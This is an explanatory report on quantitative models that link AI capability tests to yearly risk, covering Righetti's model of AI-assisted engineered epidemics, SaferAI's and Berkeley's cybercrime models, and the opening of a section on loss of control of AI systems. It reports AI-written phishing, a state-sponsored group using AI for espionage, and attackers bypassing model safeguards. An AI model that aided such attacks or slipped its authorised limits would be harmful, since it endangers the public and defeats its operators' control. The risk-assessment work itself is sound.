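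Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that combining many conditional forecasts could separate cause from evidence. Forecasters would estimate the risk for every combination of the test result and other relevant factors, such as the speed of AI progress, then compare cases that differ only in the test result. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for AI models, though forecasters would still have to think of the right factors.

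AI models may not yet be good enough at conditional forecasting. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander's article, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers thought the models had improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute nevertheless includes conditional forecasts in AIRO, such as the earlier one tied to a capability index.

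No one can rerun history to check whether a causal forecast was right, so the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game similar to *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to measure the effect. This should show how much worse AI forecasters do on causal questions than on ordinary ones, although their performance in a game may not carry over to epidemics.

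Even if a question about epidemics were perfectly worded, small differences in probability would be hard to judge. People may be able to tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance by recalling similar cases, but few have any experience that would help them tell 0.3% from 1.5%. Rejecting an annual risk of 1.5% at the 95% confidence level would take about 200 years without such an epidemic. And because o3 has already matched the top team, no one can observe what 2028 would have been like if AI had not.

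The researchers accept that the numbers are imprecise and put more weight on their direction. Josh Rosenberg, the institute's chief executive, told TIME that near-term AI capabilities could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The survey results support this as a summary of respondents' beliefs, and it is a reason to consider safeguards. But comparing a risk with a threshold also requires an estimate of its size. Under a limit of 1% a year, a rise from 0.3% to 0.5% would be acceptable and a rise to 1.5% would not. In the example above, those two results differed only in how easily an AI could pass the test without being able to help a novice.

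## A model linking AI uplift to deaths from engineered epidemics

In 2025 the research organisation GovAI published a model by Righetti that estimates expected deaths per year from the gain in laboratory skill that people get from AI. Righetti split the path from test result to deaths into six quantities, estimated each one and multiplied them. Forecasters who give a single probability for an epidemic do not have to explain that path.

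The model covers only one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people makes and releases a known virus without orders from a state or terrorist organisation. The resulting epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti chose such small actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances the most.

### Six parameters

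The formula is

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Parameter | Meaning | Main basis | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | People with the relevant education and enough money | Degree statistics | High |
| L | Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | Expert judgment | Low |
| O | Share of those who would also avoid being stopped | Reference classes and judgment | Medium |
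| R | Share who would try in a given year | Reference classes and judgment | Low |
| E | Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Expert judgment | Low |
| D | Deaths if it does | Natural epidemics | High |

A reference class is a set of comparable past events whose frequency is used to estimate an unknown one. Righetti estimated the first four parameters separately for people with PhDs in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

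The number of people (A) is the estimate closest to a direct count. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant PhD in the United States. Righetti multiplied this by 16 to cover the year groups whose skills are still current, by 0.6 for the share with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result was about 87,000, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates.

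He knew of no public study that measured how often novices succeed at the laboratory work (L). For PhDs, his sources' estimates ranged from 11%, which he derived from the survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, to 55–75%, which an earlier panel of 12 experts gave for highly skilled people. He chose 20% for PhDs and 1% for STEM graduates. Success depends heavily on persistence. Past plots suggest that about half of attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, and according to the survey, 85% of STEM graduates' potential successes would come from those who spent at least six months. AI would therefore have to help people succeed within a few months to add much risk.

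For the share who avoid being stopped (O), Righetti based his lower bound on plots to assassinate US presidents, of which 2 in 32 injured the target, and his upper bound on elaborate heists, of which 18 in 23 succeeded. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic (E) is his judgment after private conversations with experts. He multiplied three probabilities, 40%, 50% and 80%, to get 16%, which he rounded to 20%.

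The estimates of deaths (D) come from studies of natural epidemics, including the one by Marani and colleagues. Most of these sources imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Even with good evidence for this parameter, the estimate therefore depends on how the analyst treats the tail of the distribution.

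### From laboratory skill to yearly risk

Righetti's summary gives these rounded values for the risk without AI help:

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Technically able (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Not stopped (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
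| Attack becomes an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic (D) | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Multiplying the first three rows gives about 20,000 PhDs who could carry out an attack. At a yearly rate of 0.3 attacks per million people, they would make 0.006 attacks a year. STEM graduates add 0.002 and everyone else adds 0.0007. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is 0.17%. Righetti reports 0.15%, or about one epidemic in 670 years.

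The AI case assumes two test results. In a three-month randomised trial, the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza is 10 percentage points higher with AI than without it. AI also helps such graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti therefore raised the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%. He assumed that the same AI would double the PhDs' rate and multiply everyone else's by ten. He also doubled intent among the two less expert groups, because more people may try something that looks achievable.

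He left O unchanged because he assumed that two effects cancel. AI would help attackers avoid being stopped, but the people who could make a virus only with its help would be less capable on average than those who could make one without it.

| Changes, added one after another | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.17% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.57% |
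| PhDs' success doubles and everyone else's rises tenfold | 0.81% |
| Intent doubles among STEM graduates and everyone else | 1.4% |

Only a third of the increase comes from the effect the trial would measure. The doubling of intent accounts for nearly half, although the shares would differ if the changes were applied in a different order. Righetti also found a strong interaction between skill and intent. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when only STEM graduates' laboratory success was raised, to 10%, and below 33,000 when only their intent was raised, to 1 per million, but exceeded 100,000 when both were raised.

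One row in the summary is mislabelled. The label defines O as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the chapter that estimates O uses the same figures as the share who get through, as do the calculations above. Following the label literally would change the result for the AI case to 2.4%, while the baseline would, by coincidence, stay at 0.17%.

### Why the simulation gives different figures

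Righetti reports 1.05% for the AI case, although multiplying the rounded values gives 1.4%. He gave each parameter a probability distribution, usually a lognormal for quantities and a beta for shares, since a beta distribution stays between 0 and 100%. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew a random value for every parameter and multiplied them, repeating this 100,000 times. His headline figures are the medians of these results.

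The rounded values mix medians and means. The 90% range for the PhDs' laboratory success is 5% to 50%. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 16% and a mean of 20%, and the table gives 20%. Multiplying several such values overstates the median of the product. The rounded values imply a 0.6% yearly chance of an attack by a PhD, while the simulation gives 0.35%.

Adding up the three groups has the opposite effect. Their simulated medians are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which sum to 0.5%, but the simulated chance of an attack by anyone is about 1%. In many draws, at least one group has an unusually high rate, which raises the median of the total. In the baseline, the two effects nearly cancel.

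O accounts for much of the gap in the AI case. Righetti's later tables give 26% for the two less expert groups instead of 33%. These figures are close to the median and mean, respectively, of the same range, 10% to 70%. Using 26% lowers the product from 1.4% to 1.1%.

The choice between means and medians matters more for deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000 without AI help and 14,000 with it. He calls these expected deaths, but each figure is the median of many simulated values for expected deaths. If those values are roughly lognormal, their means are about four times as high, around 8,000 and 58,000. Using means, AI would add about 50,000 deaths a year instead of 12,000.

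### How wide the intervals are

The 90% credible interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without AI help and 0.15% to 13% with it. Expected deaths range from 146 to 35,000 a year without AI help and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

The two probability intervals overlap, but this does not mean that AI might make no difference. Overestimating intent raises both probabilities, so the error largely cancels in the comparison. Righetti estimates the increase at about 1 percentage point, with a range of 0.1 to 10.

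The ranges for intent and deaths add the most uncertainty to the results. For the PhDs, who account for most of the baseline risk, the upper end of each of these ranges is 100 times the lower end. The ranges for the number of PhDs and their laboratory success span a factor of 10, and those for the other two parameters are narrower. If the parameters are independent and lognormal, intent and deaths together account for about three-quarters of the variance in the logarithm of expected deaths.

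This limits how much a laboratory trial can narrow the estimate of expected deaths. For STEM graduates without AI help, combining the six ranges in the same way gives a 90% interval for expected deaths whose upper end is about 2,900 times its lower end. Measuring their laboratory success perfectly would reduce that ratio only to about 1,200.

Righetti's range for deaths also includes chance variation in epidemic size. A range for expected harm should include only uncertainty about the average, so Righetti's is probably too wide in this respect.

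### What the reviewers thought

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft in March and April 2025. The organisers asked them to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 and the superforecasters $400. The reviewers estimated each parameter, saw what the model implied and then gave final estimates, which could differ from the model's. The table shows median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

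| | Righetti | All 11 reviewers | Six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance, AI case | 1.05% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 5,000 (58–237,000) |
| Deaths a year, AI case | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

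The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own. The reviewers also disagreed more than their combined intervals show. Each end of an interval is the median of the reviewers' answers for that end, and for several parameters some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

The experts' medians don't fit together well either. Their median probability of an epidemic tripled in the AI case, but their median expected deaths rose by only 40%, which would imply that the average epidemic became less than half as deadly. This mismatch probably comes from taking the median of six people's answers separately for each question.

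In written comments, four reviewers said that people with technical degrees were less likely to become violent extremists, and two argued the opposite. Three declined to raise their estimates of intent for the AI case, and one of them called doing so too speculative. Five doubted that O was a useful parameter to estimate. One did not believe that AI would solve a lone attacker's technical problems.

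### Intent, correlation and missing actors

The model has so few parameters that a critic can replace one number and see how the result changes, and a web version does the arithmetic. Outsiders can also change the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, but they can't fully check that value because Righetti withheld some of the reasoning for security reasons.

Intent is harder to examine because almost nobody can observe it. Righetti's methods gave estimates for STEM graduates ranging from 0.00002 to 100 attempts per million people a year, and he treated the extremes as bounds. Official records miss plots that police stopped quietly or attackers abandoned. Public US records imply about one ricin incident every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use the poison.

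If people without the necessary skill tried as often as people with it, his baseline values would imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all of them failures. An intelligence agency could check that number against its own files.

An error in the estimate of intent changes the size of the risk much more than it changes the factor by which AI multiplies that risk. If intent were ten times lower in every group, the risks with and without AI would both fall tenfold, so AI would still multiply the risk by about seven. The added risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points a year, which is still 90 times a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. Such a limit might apply only to epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, however. Righetti's range for deaths puts about 95% of epidemics above that size, which seems high given that the model includes any epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths.

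Correlation between the stages also affects the estimate. Suppose 1% of graduates can do the laboratory work and 20% can avoid being stopped. If the two abilities are unrelated, 0.2% can do both, but if everyone who can do the laboratory work can also avoid being stopped, 1% can. Righetti therefore estimated O only for people who had already succeeded in the laboratory, and raised it by judgment instead of adding a correlation to the model. He gives the adjusted value for graduates as 50% in the text but uses 26% or 33% in the tables. If O is 50% for both less expert groups, the rounded values give 0.20% for the baseline and 2.0% for the AI case.

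One reviewer pointed out that someone skilled in the laboratory may not be skilled at secrecy. Righetti warned reviewers about what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many steps often underestimate its probability because they forget that success at one step makes success at the next more likely.

The model leaves out states, larger groups, laboratory accidents and weapons that do not spread from person to person. Righetti therefore suggests treating his figures as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI that passes these tests. They are a lower bound only if his estimates for lone attackers are not too high. The figures also assume that nobody adds further safeguards, since they are meant to show what safeguards would be worth.

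He considered a second scenario in which AI also identifies a virus more likely to cause a pandemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because he assumed that each epidemic would kill four times as many people.

### Sceptical readings

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence available in late 2024 and found that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. An early classroom exercise had suggested that chatbots could help students plan an attack, but it had no comparison group that used only the internet. Later exercises with 45 and 100 participants included such a group and found no statistically significant benefit from AI.

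Their more lasting objection is that an attacker needs equipment, materials and practical skill as well as information. Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better information with success at the later steps, and they recommended analysing the whole chain. Righetti's model does this, but it relies mostly on judgments because such studies were still lacking. Peppin and colleagues also cited estimates that only 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and materials. Righetti's simulated figure is 89,000, with an interval of 23,000 to 405,000, which includes the cited figure.

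The evidence on AI's abilities has changed since then. The forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts that OpenAI had reversed its assessment by April 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on computer-based biology tasks for up to 13 hours. Those with access to AI models did substantially better than those with only the internet, and beat expert baselines on several tests.

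Laboratory results are less clear. The mid-2025 trial of novices did not find the gain that Righetti's AI case assumes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. If the gains go mainly to people with this training, a trial that recruits STEM graduates in general could underestimate the effect on those most able to use AI, because many STEM graduates have not studied biology at university.

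Other sceptics doubt that a lack of skill is what prevents attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that having the skills to use a bioweapon does not mean wanting to use one. US universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. She adds that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen attacks in history, too few to tell whether knowledge or something else is the main barrier.

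Righetti's low values for intent already reflect this rarity. At his rate, and without AI help, the 150,000 PhDs would make a serious attempt only about once every 22 years. The model therefore predicts a long period without an attack, but because attempts would be so rare, the record cannot confirm the model.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices. This is consistent with Righetti's baseline, in which biology PhDs account for about 70% of the total in the rounded calculation. In his AI case, however, STEM graduates account for 63%. This reversal depends on his assumptions that their laboratory success jumps and their intent doubles.

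### Later models

Anterola and colleagues apply the usual three-factor formula for expected loss to biological attacks, measuring harm in casualties. They divide the chance of success into stages and argue that AI may make little difference if it helps only with information while the physical stages remain very hard. But because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance of success, even if the physical stages keep the absolute risk low. They assign no values to the number of biological attacks or their casualties, so their formula does not yet produce a figure to compare with Righetti's.

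Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, propose two scores for AI models, one analogous to expected casualties per incident and the other to expected casualties per year. Their attack path has four stages, from research to deployment. They also tabulate the average casualties of past events since 1975 for individual agents. These averages come from real attacks and accidents, so they are easier to verify than deaths in an imagined epidemic. But few people have died in biological attacks, so the averages would leave out the very large epidemics that dominate Righetti's totals.

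Some analysts describe AI's effect on risk in words instead of numbers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parameters and judges that AI-assisted planning is "likely or probable" to raise two of them, with a "realistic possibility" of raising the third. These phrases are no more precise than the evidence supports, and experts may agree on them more easily than on a probability. But they describe only how likely the risk is to rise, not by how much. The same phrase could describe an increase from 0.15% to 0.16% a year or one from 0.15% to 1.05%, though only the larger one would exceed a limit of 0.5%.

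## Attack-path and Bayesian network models of AI-enabled cybercrime

Righetti's model of engineered epidemics represents all the laboratory work with a single probability. Analysts of cybercrime usually divide an attack into many more steps, partly because they have more data. Criminals attack thousands of organisations every year, and security companies publish figures on how often attackers get past each kind of defence. These figures provide a rough baseline for the risk without AI, but analysts still rely on expert judgment to estimate how much AI adds.

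### Attack trees and Bayesian networks

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. At an AND node, the attacker has to complete every step below it, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities. At an OR node, any one of the steps is enough. If two routes work independently with probabilities A and B, the chance that at least one works is A + B − AB. For example, an attacker who can try two independent routes that each work 30% of the time has a 51% chance of success, compared with 30% for an attacker who has time for only one.

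Most attacks contain a long chain of AND steps, which must all succeed, so small improvements in each step compound. An attack with five steps that each succeed 60% of the time will succeed 7.8% of the time. If AI raises each step's success rate by a quarter, to 75%, the attack will succeed 23.7% of the time, about three times as often. Defensive improvements compound too. Lowering each step's success rate from 75% to 65% would reduce the attack's success rate to 11.6% and undo about three-quarters of the attackers' gain.

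As in Righetti's model, the probability for each step has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has five steps and half of all companies have weak security. Attackers complete each step 90% of the time against those companies and 30% of the time against the rest. The average for each step is 60%, and multiplying the five averages gives a 7.8% chance that the whole attack succeeds. The correct figure is 29.6%, because an attacker who has already completed several steps is almost certainly inside a weakly defended company, where the next step is easy.

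A Bayesian network represents such dependencies. Each node is an uncertain variable, and arrows run from each variable to those it influences. A table at each node gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. In the example, a node for the company's security would have arrows to all five steps. When the analyst enters a new fact, the network updates the other probabilities using Bayes' theorem. After four successful steps, the probability that the company has weak security rises from 50% to 99%, and the chance of completing the fifth step rises from 60% to 89%.

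### A pilot with one benchmark and one step

In March 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a pilot that linked one AI benchmark to one step of a cyberattack. The step was creating and using malware, which had the 25% baseline mentioned earlier. The benchmark, Cybench, is a set of 40 hacking puzzles from security competitions, with the fastest human team's solution time recorded for each. Murray and colleagues chose five puzzles with times between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts estimated a criminal group's chance of success if this was the hardest puzzle its AI model could solve.

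The experts thought a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise the chance of success to 40–65%. This range comes from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, seven completed the two-hour workshop, and two of those had misunderstood the question. The remaining five had worked in two groups that disagreed. For a model that could solve the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest human team four hours, the three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while the two in the other settled on 33%.

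Both groups had the same information about what the AI could do. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them greatly. The second group thought that competition puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware development involves many connected ones. It also thought that few criminals know how to use AI effectively. Testing AI models on more puzzles would not settle the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend evaluations closer to the real task, such as trials that compare people's success with and without AI.

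### Nine models of whole attacks

SaferAI extended this method to whole attacks in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, ranging from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. The others include data theft, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. Each model calculates

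expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

SaferAI selected only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the nine are not a representative sample of cybercrime.

The published example concerns ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In the baseline, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. This gives 128 successful attacks and $102 million in losses a year. Nine of the steps in an attack can fail. Five have success rates of 50–80%, and the chance of getting through all five is 11%. Attackers usually succeed at the other four, which lower the overall success rate to 6.4%.

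The baselines come from incident reports, surveys and case studies, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. The sources often conflict. One security company put the average ransom payment at about $550,000 and another at $3.9 million, though for different years. Figures for the share of victims who pay ranged from about 30% to more than half.

As a check, SaferAI scaled up the ransoms in its example to cover all ransomware groups and got about $600 million a year, compared with a recorded worldwide total of $813 million in 2024. The rough match supports the product of the factors but not their individual values, since 100 attempts per group with a 12.8% success rate would give the same total. The comparison also doesn't test recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage in the model.

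### From benchmark scores to losses

To estimate AI's effect, SaferAI linked each factor to Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. It found no suitable benchmark for some factors. For ransom negotiation, it used Cybench, which does not test negotiation.

The risk models have two AI settings. "State of the art" represents the best scores available in October 2025, and "saturated" represents an AI model that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from both benchmarks. SaferAI had to approximate when converting real scores into these settings, because AI models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result was five solved tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so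 SaferAI treated the AI model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The state-of-the-art estimates therefore describe a hypothetical AI model that is better at easy tasks than the real one and worse at hard ones.

SaferAI fitted a distribution to each expert's lowest, highest and most likely values, using a beta distribution for probabilities and a PERT distribution for quantities. A PERT distribution has fixed ends, and its mean is

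(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the number of criminal groups is most likely 10, but could be anywhere from 5 to 100, the mean is 24.

Each run of SaferAI's Monte Carlo simulation took all its values from one randomly chosen expert, because experts who give a high estimate for one factor may do the same for others. Suppose one expert expects 10 groups, 100 attempts per group and a 5% success rate, or 50 successful attacks a year. Another expects 40 groups, 400 attempts per group and a 20% success rate, or 3,200. The average is 1,625 successful attacks a year. Drawing each factor separately from a random expert would lower the average to 781, because most runs would mix high and low estimates. SaferAI's method avoids this error, but its average depends heavily on the experts with the highest estimates.

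### Nine experts with 50 estimates each

SaferAI used a panel of human experts for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in two rounds of estimates under the IDEA protocol. The model had ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with a range and reasons for each.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI model became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit.

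But the experts also disagreed about what holds criminals back. Some thought AI would bring in new attackers by replacing technical skill. Others pointed out that ransomware operators may demand a deposit from new partners, and that victims take threats more seriously from a group with a reputation. AI could automate much of the work, allowing more attacks, but a group that attacks more often attracts more attention from the police. The experts were especially divided over whether an AI model that is good at hacking would also help negotiate a ransom.

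A few answers look like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor with AI at only a third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. In a panel of nine, one such answer can noticeably change the average.

### AI-simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the panel with Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It prompted the model to answer as five fictional specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

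The simulated experts also answered the questions about ransomware attacks on smaller companies, so SaferAI could compare them with the human panel. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower.

Because the model multiplies its factors, these differences compound. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk from AI, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Without data on actual losses from AI-assisted attacks, nobody can tell which group was closer to the truth. Eight scenarios had no human panel, so no comparison is possible for them.

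The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence because one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced all of their answers. The state-of-the-art setting also used Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score, so its estimates for that setting concern how much an AI model like itself would help criminals. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model, which is inconsistent because SaferAI defined each capability level to include everything below it.

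### Where AI raised the estimated losses

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the October 2025 level raised expected losses above the baseline. The largest relative increase was for invoice fraud by amateurs, because the simulated experts thought AI could already write personalised emails and research targets. Expected losses were higher still at the saturated level. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

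In the ransomware example, the changes at each step are modest. For the five steps with baseline success rates of 50–80%, the simulated experts' most likely values with state-of-the-art AI were 2 to 11 percentage points higher. Together, these changes raise an attempt's chance of success from 6.4% to about 10%.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state, the results implied that state-of-the-art AI would reduce losses. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to the simulated experts' narrower ranges. In the example above, a range of 5 to 100 criminal groups with a most likely value of 10 gives a mean of 24. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 12 but narrows the range to 5 to 25, the mean falls to 13. This lowers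 expected losses even though the expert's best guess is that AI brings in more attackers.

Recent events also cast doubt on the espionage result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work of spying on government agencies and technology companies. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly hinders skilled attackers, although a single campaign cannot show how much AI changes total losses from espionage.

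Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help with comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Even these comparisons require caution, because the width of the simulated experts' ranges may have turned an increase into a decrease.

In the companion paper on their method, Murray and colleagues hope such models will eventually let an analyst say, for example, with 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI model scores above a certain level. They also discuss an alternative by Rodriguez and colleagues, who identified the steps that take up most of an attacker's resources and measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. This avoids estimating a probability for every step, but an analyst would still have to estimate how many more attacks criminals would make if attacks became cheaper.

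### Defences, extreme losses and newer AI models

SaferAI's risk models include attackers' use of better AI but hold defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt new tools faster. If defenders catch up, the models will overstate the losses. SaferAI also assumes that criminals can use all of an AI model's abilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by modifying a model that anyone can download. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that attackers get this access, which would let a developer estimate how much its safeguards reduce the risk.

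The models could err in the other direction if experts overlook the dependence between steps. SaferAI asked experts to assume for each step that the attacker had completed the previous one. In the earlier example with weak and strong companies, the correct answers for the five steps would be 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. An expert who forgot this assumption and answered 60% each time would underestimate the chance of a successful attack almost fourfold. The models also treat every step as a complete success or a complete failure, although an attacker who steals only half of the data can still do a lot of damage.

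A more basic problem for a regulator concerned with catastrophes is that the models calculate the average loss per year, not the probability that a single attack will cause more than $1 billion in damage, the kind of event that California's SB 53 covers. Their ranges show how uncertain the experts are about that average. PERT distributions also have fixed ends, so they poorly fit the heavy tails in past cyber losses. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

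A regulator also cannot add up the nine results to get the total risk from cybercrime, because SaferAI defined each scenario narrowly to make it easier to estimate. Entirely new kinds of attack are even harder to estimate, because their baseline is zero attackers and zero attempts, which leaves nothing for AI to multiply.

The benchmark scores are also out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench. Later that year, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks Anthropic tested it on. AI models have become far better at hacking since then, so the October 2025 setting no longer describes what the best models could do for an attacker.

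The saturated setting is probably closer, but because it is the top of the scale, it cannot distinguish an AI model that can barely solve the hardest puzzles from one that can do far more, such as break into a well-defended network without human help. The virology threshold in the 2025 survey has the same limitation.

### The Berkeley proposal and its phishing example

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks to make AI developers' cyber thresholds measurable. They found that most of these thresholds relied on undefined terms such as "meaningful" uplift and treated danger as a yes-or-no question. Many developers also compared a new model only with existing AI models, which can hide how much risk builds up over successive releases. If each new model raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, the risk more than doubles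 after eight releases.

A few developers had included numbers in their thresholds. Magic, an AI company, set one of its thresholds at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of discovering new vulnerabilities or breaking into critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's policy suggested rating a model high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on important hacking tasks, but OpenAI later removed this measure. Both figures measure how much a model helps an attacker, not the probability of harm.

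Under the Berkeley proposal, analysts would split a threshold into variables they can measure or estimate, such as how convincing AI-written messages are. Arrows would connect these variables to a final node with states ranging from "low" to "intolerable". Where data are scarce, analysts would treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert estimates that 20% of attacks succeed, and the analysts count this as 10 observations. If 12 of the next 30 attacks succeed, the combined estimate is (2 + 12) / 40, or 35%. The expert's estimate has less influence as real cases accumulate.

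Analysts could also use the network to reason backwards from a rise in successful attacks to its likely causes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the network by feeding it data from before a known incident, such as the November 2025 espionage campaign, and checking whether it would have predicted the incident.

Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their worked example, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or other information. Unlike SaferAI's models, the example includes defences such as email filters. They cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which AI researched the targets and wrote the messages without human help. Of the people who received these messages, 54% clicked the link, a rate similar to that for messages written by human experts. The rate for ordinary phishing messages was 12%. The same study found that an AI model detected 97.25% of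 phishing messages without flagging any legitimate ones.

If every company used a detector this good, only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages would lead to a click. If half of companies used one, the figure would be 28%. About 80% of companies would have to use one before AI-written phishing did no better than ordinary phishing does without detectors. An analyst can therefore infer little about the resulting harm from an evaluation of how well an AI model writes phishing messages without also knowing how many companies use good detectors. The calculation is probably too favourable to defenders, since criminals can test their messages on a detector and rewrite them before sending.

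Attack counts are harder to build into a network. An industry group recorded about four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020. ChatGPT came out roughly halfway through this period, but two totals five years apart cannot show how much of the increase was due to AI.

Jackson and colleagues published a diagram of part of the phishing network as an illustration but gave no estimate of how much AI adds to losses from phishing. They report that no standard method exists for converting AI evaluation results into probabilities. SaferAI asks experts to make this conversion, and the two groups in its pilot disagreed on it.

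## Scenario estimates for loss of control of AI systems

Scenario estimates for loss of control have no existing incidents to start from, unlike models of cybercrime, which start from attacks that criminals already make. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results.

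Analysts also have no agreed account of the steps from cause to harm. In a misuse scenario, they can assume an attacker's goal and work out what the attacker would have to do, but in a loss-of-control scenario the AI system's aims are among the unknowns. Definitions of loss of control also differ. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collected scenarios from the literature and kept those that met at least one of four definitions, taken from an EU code of practice, a US bill and two international expert documents. It graded them by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to stop the AI system from acting further and to interrupt harm already under way.

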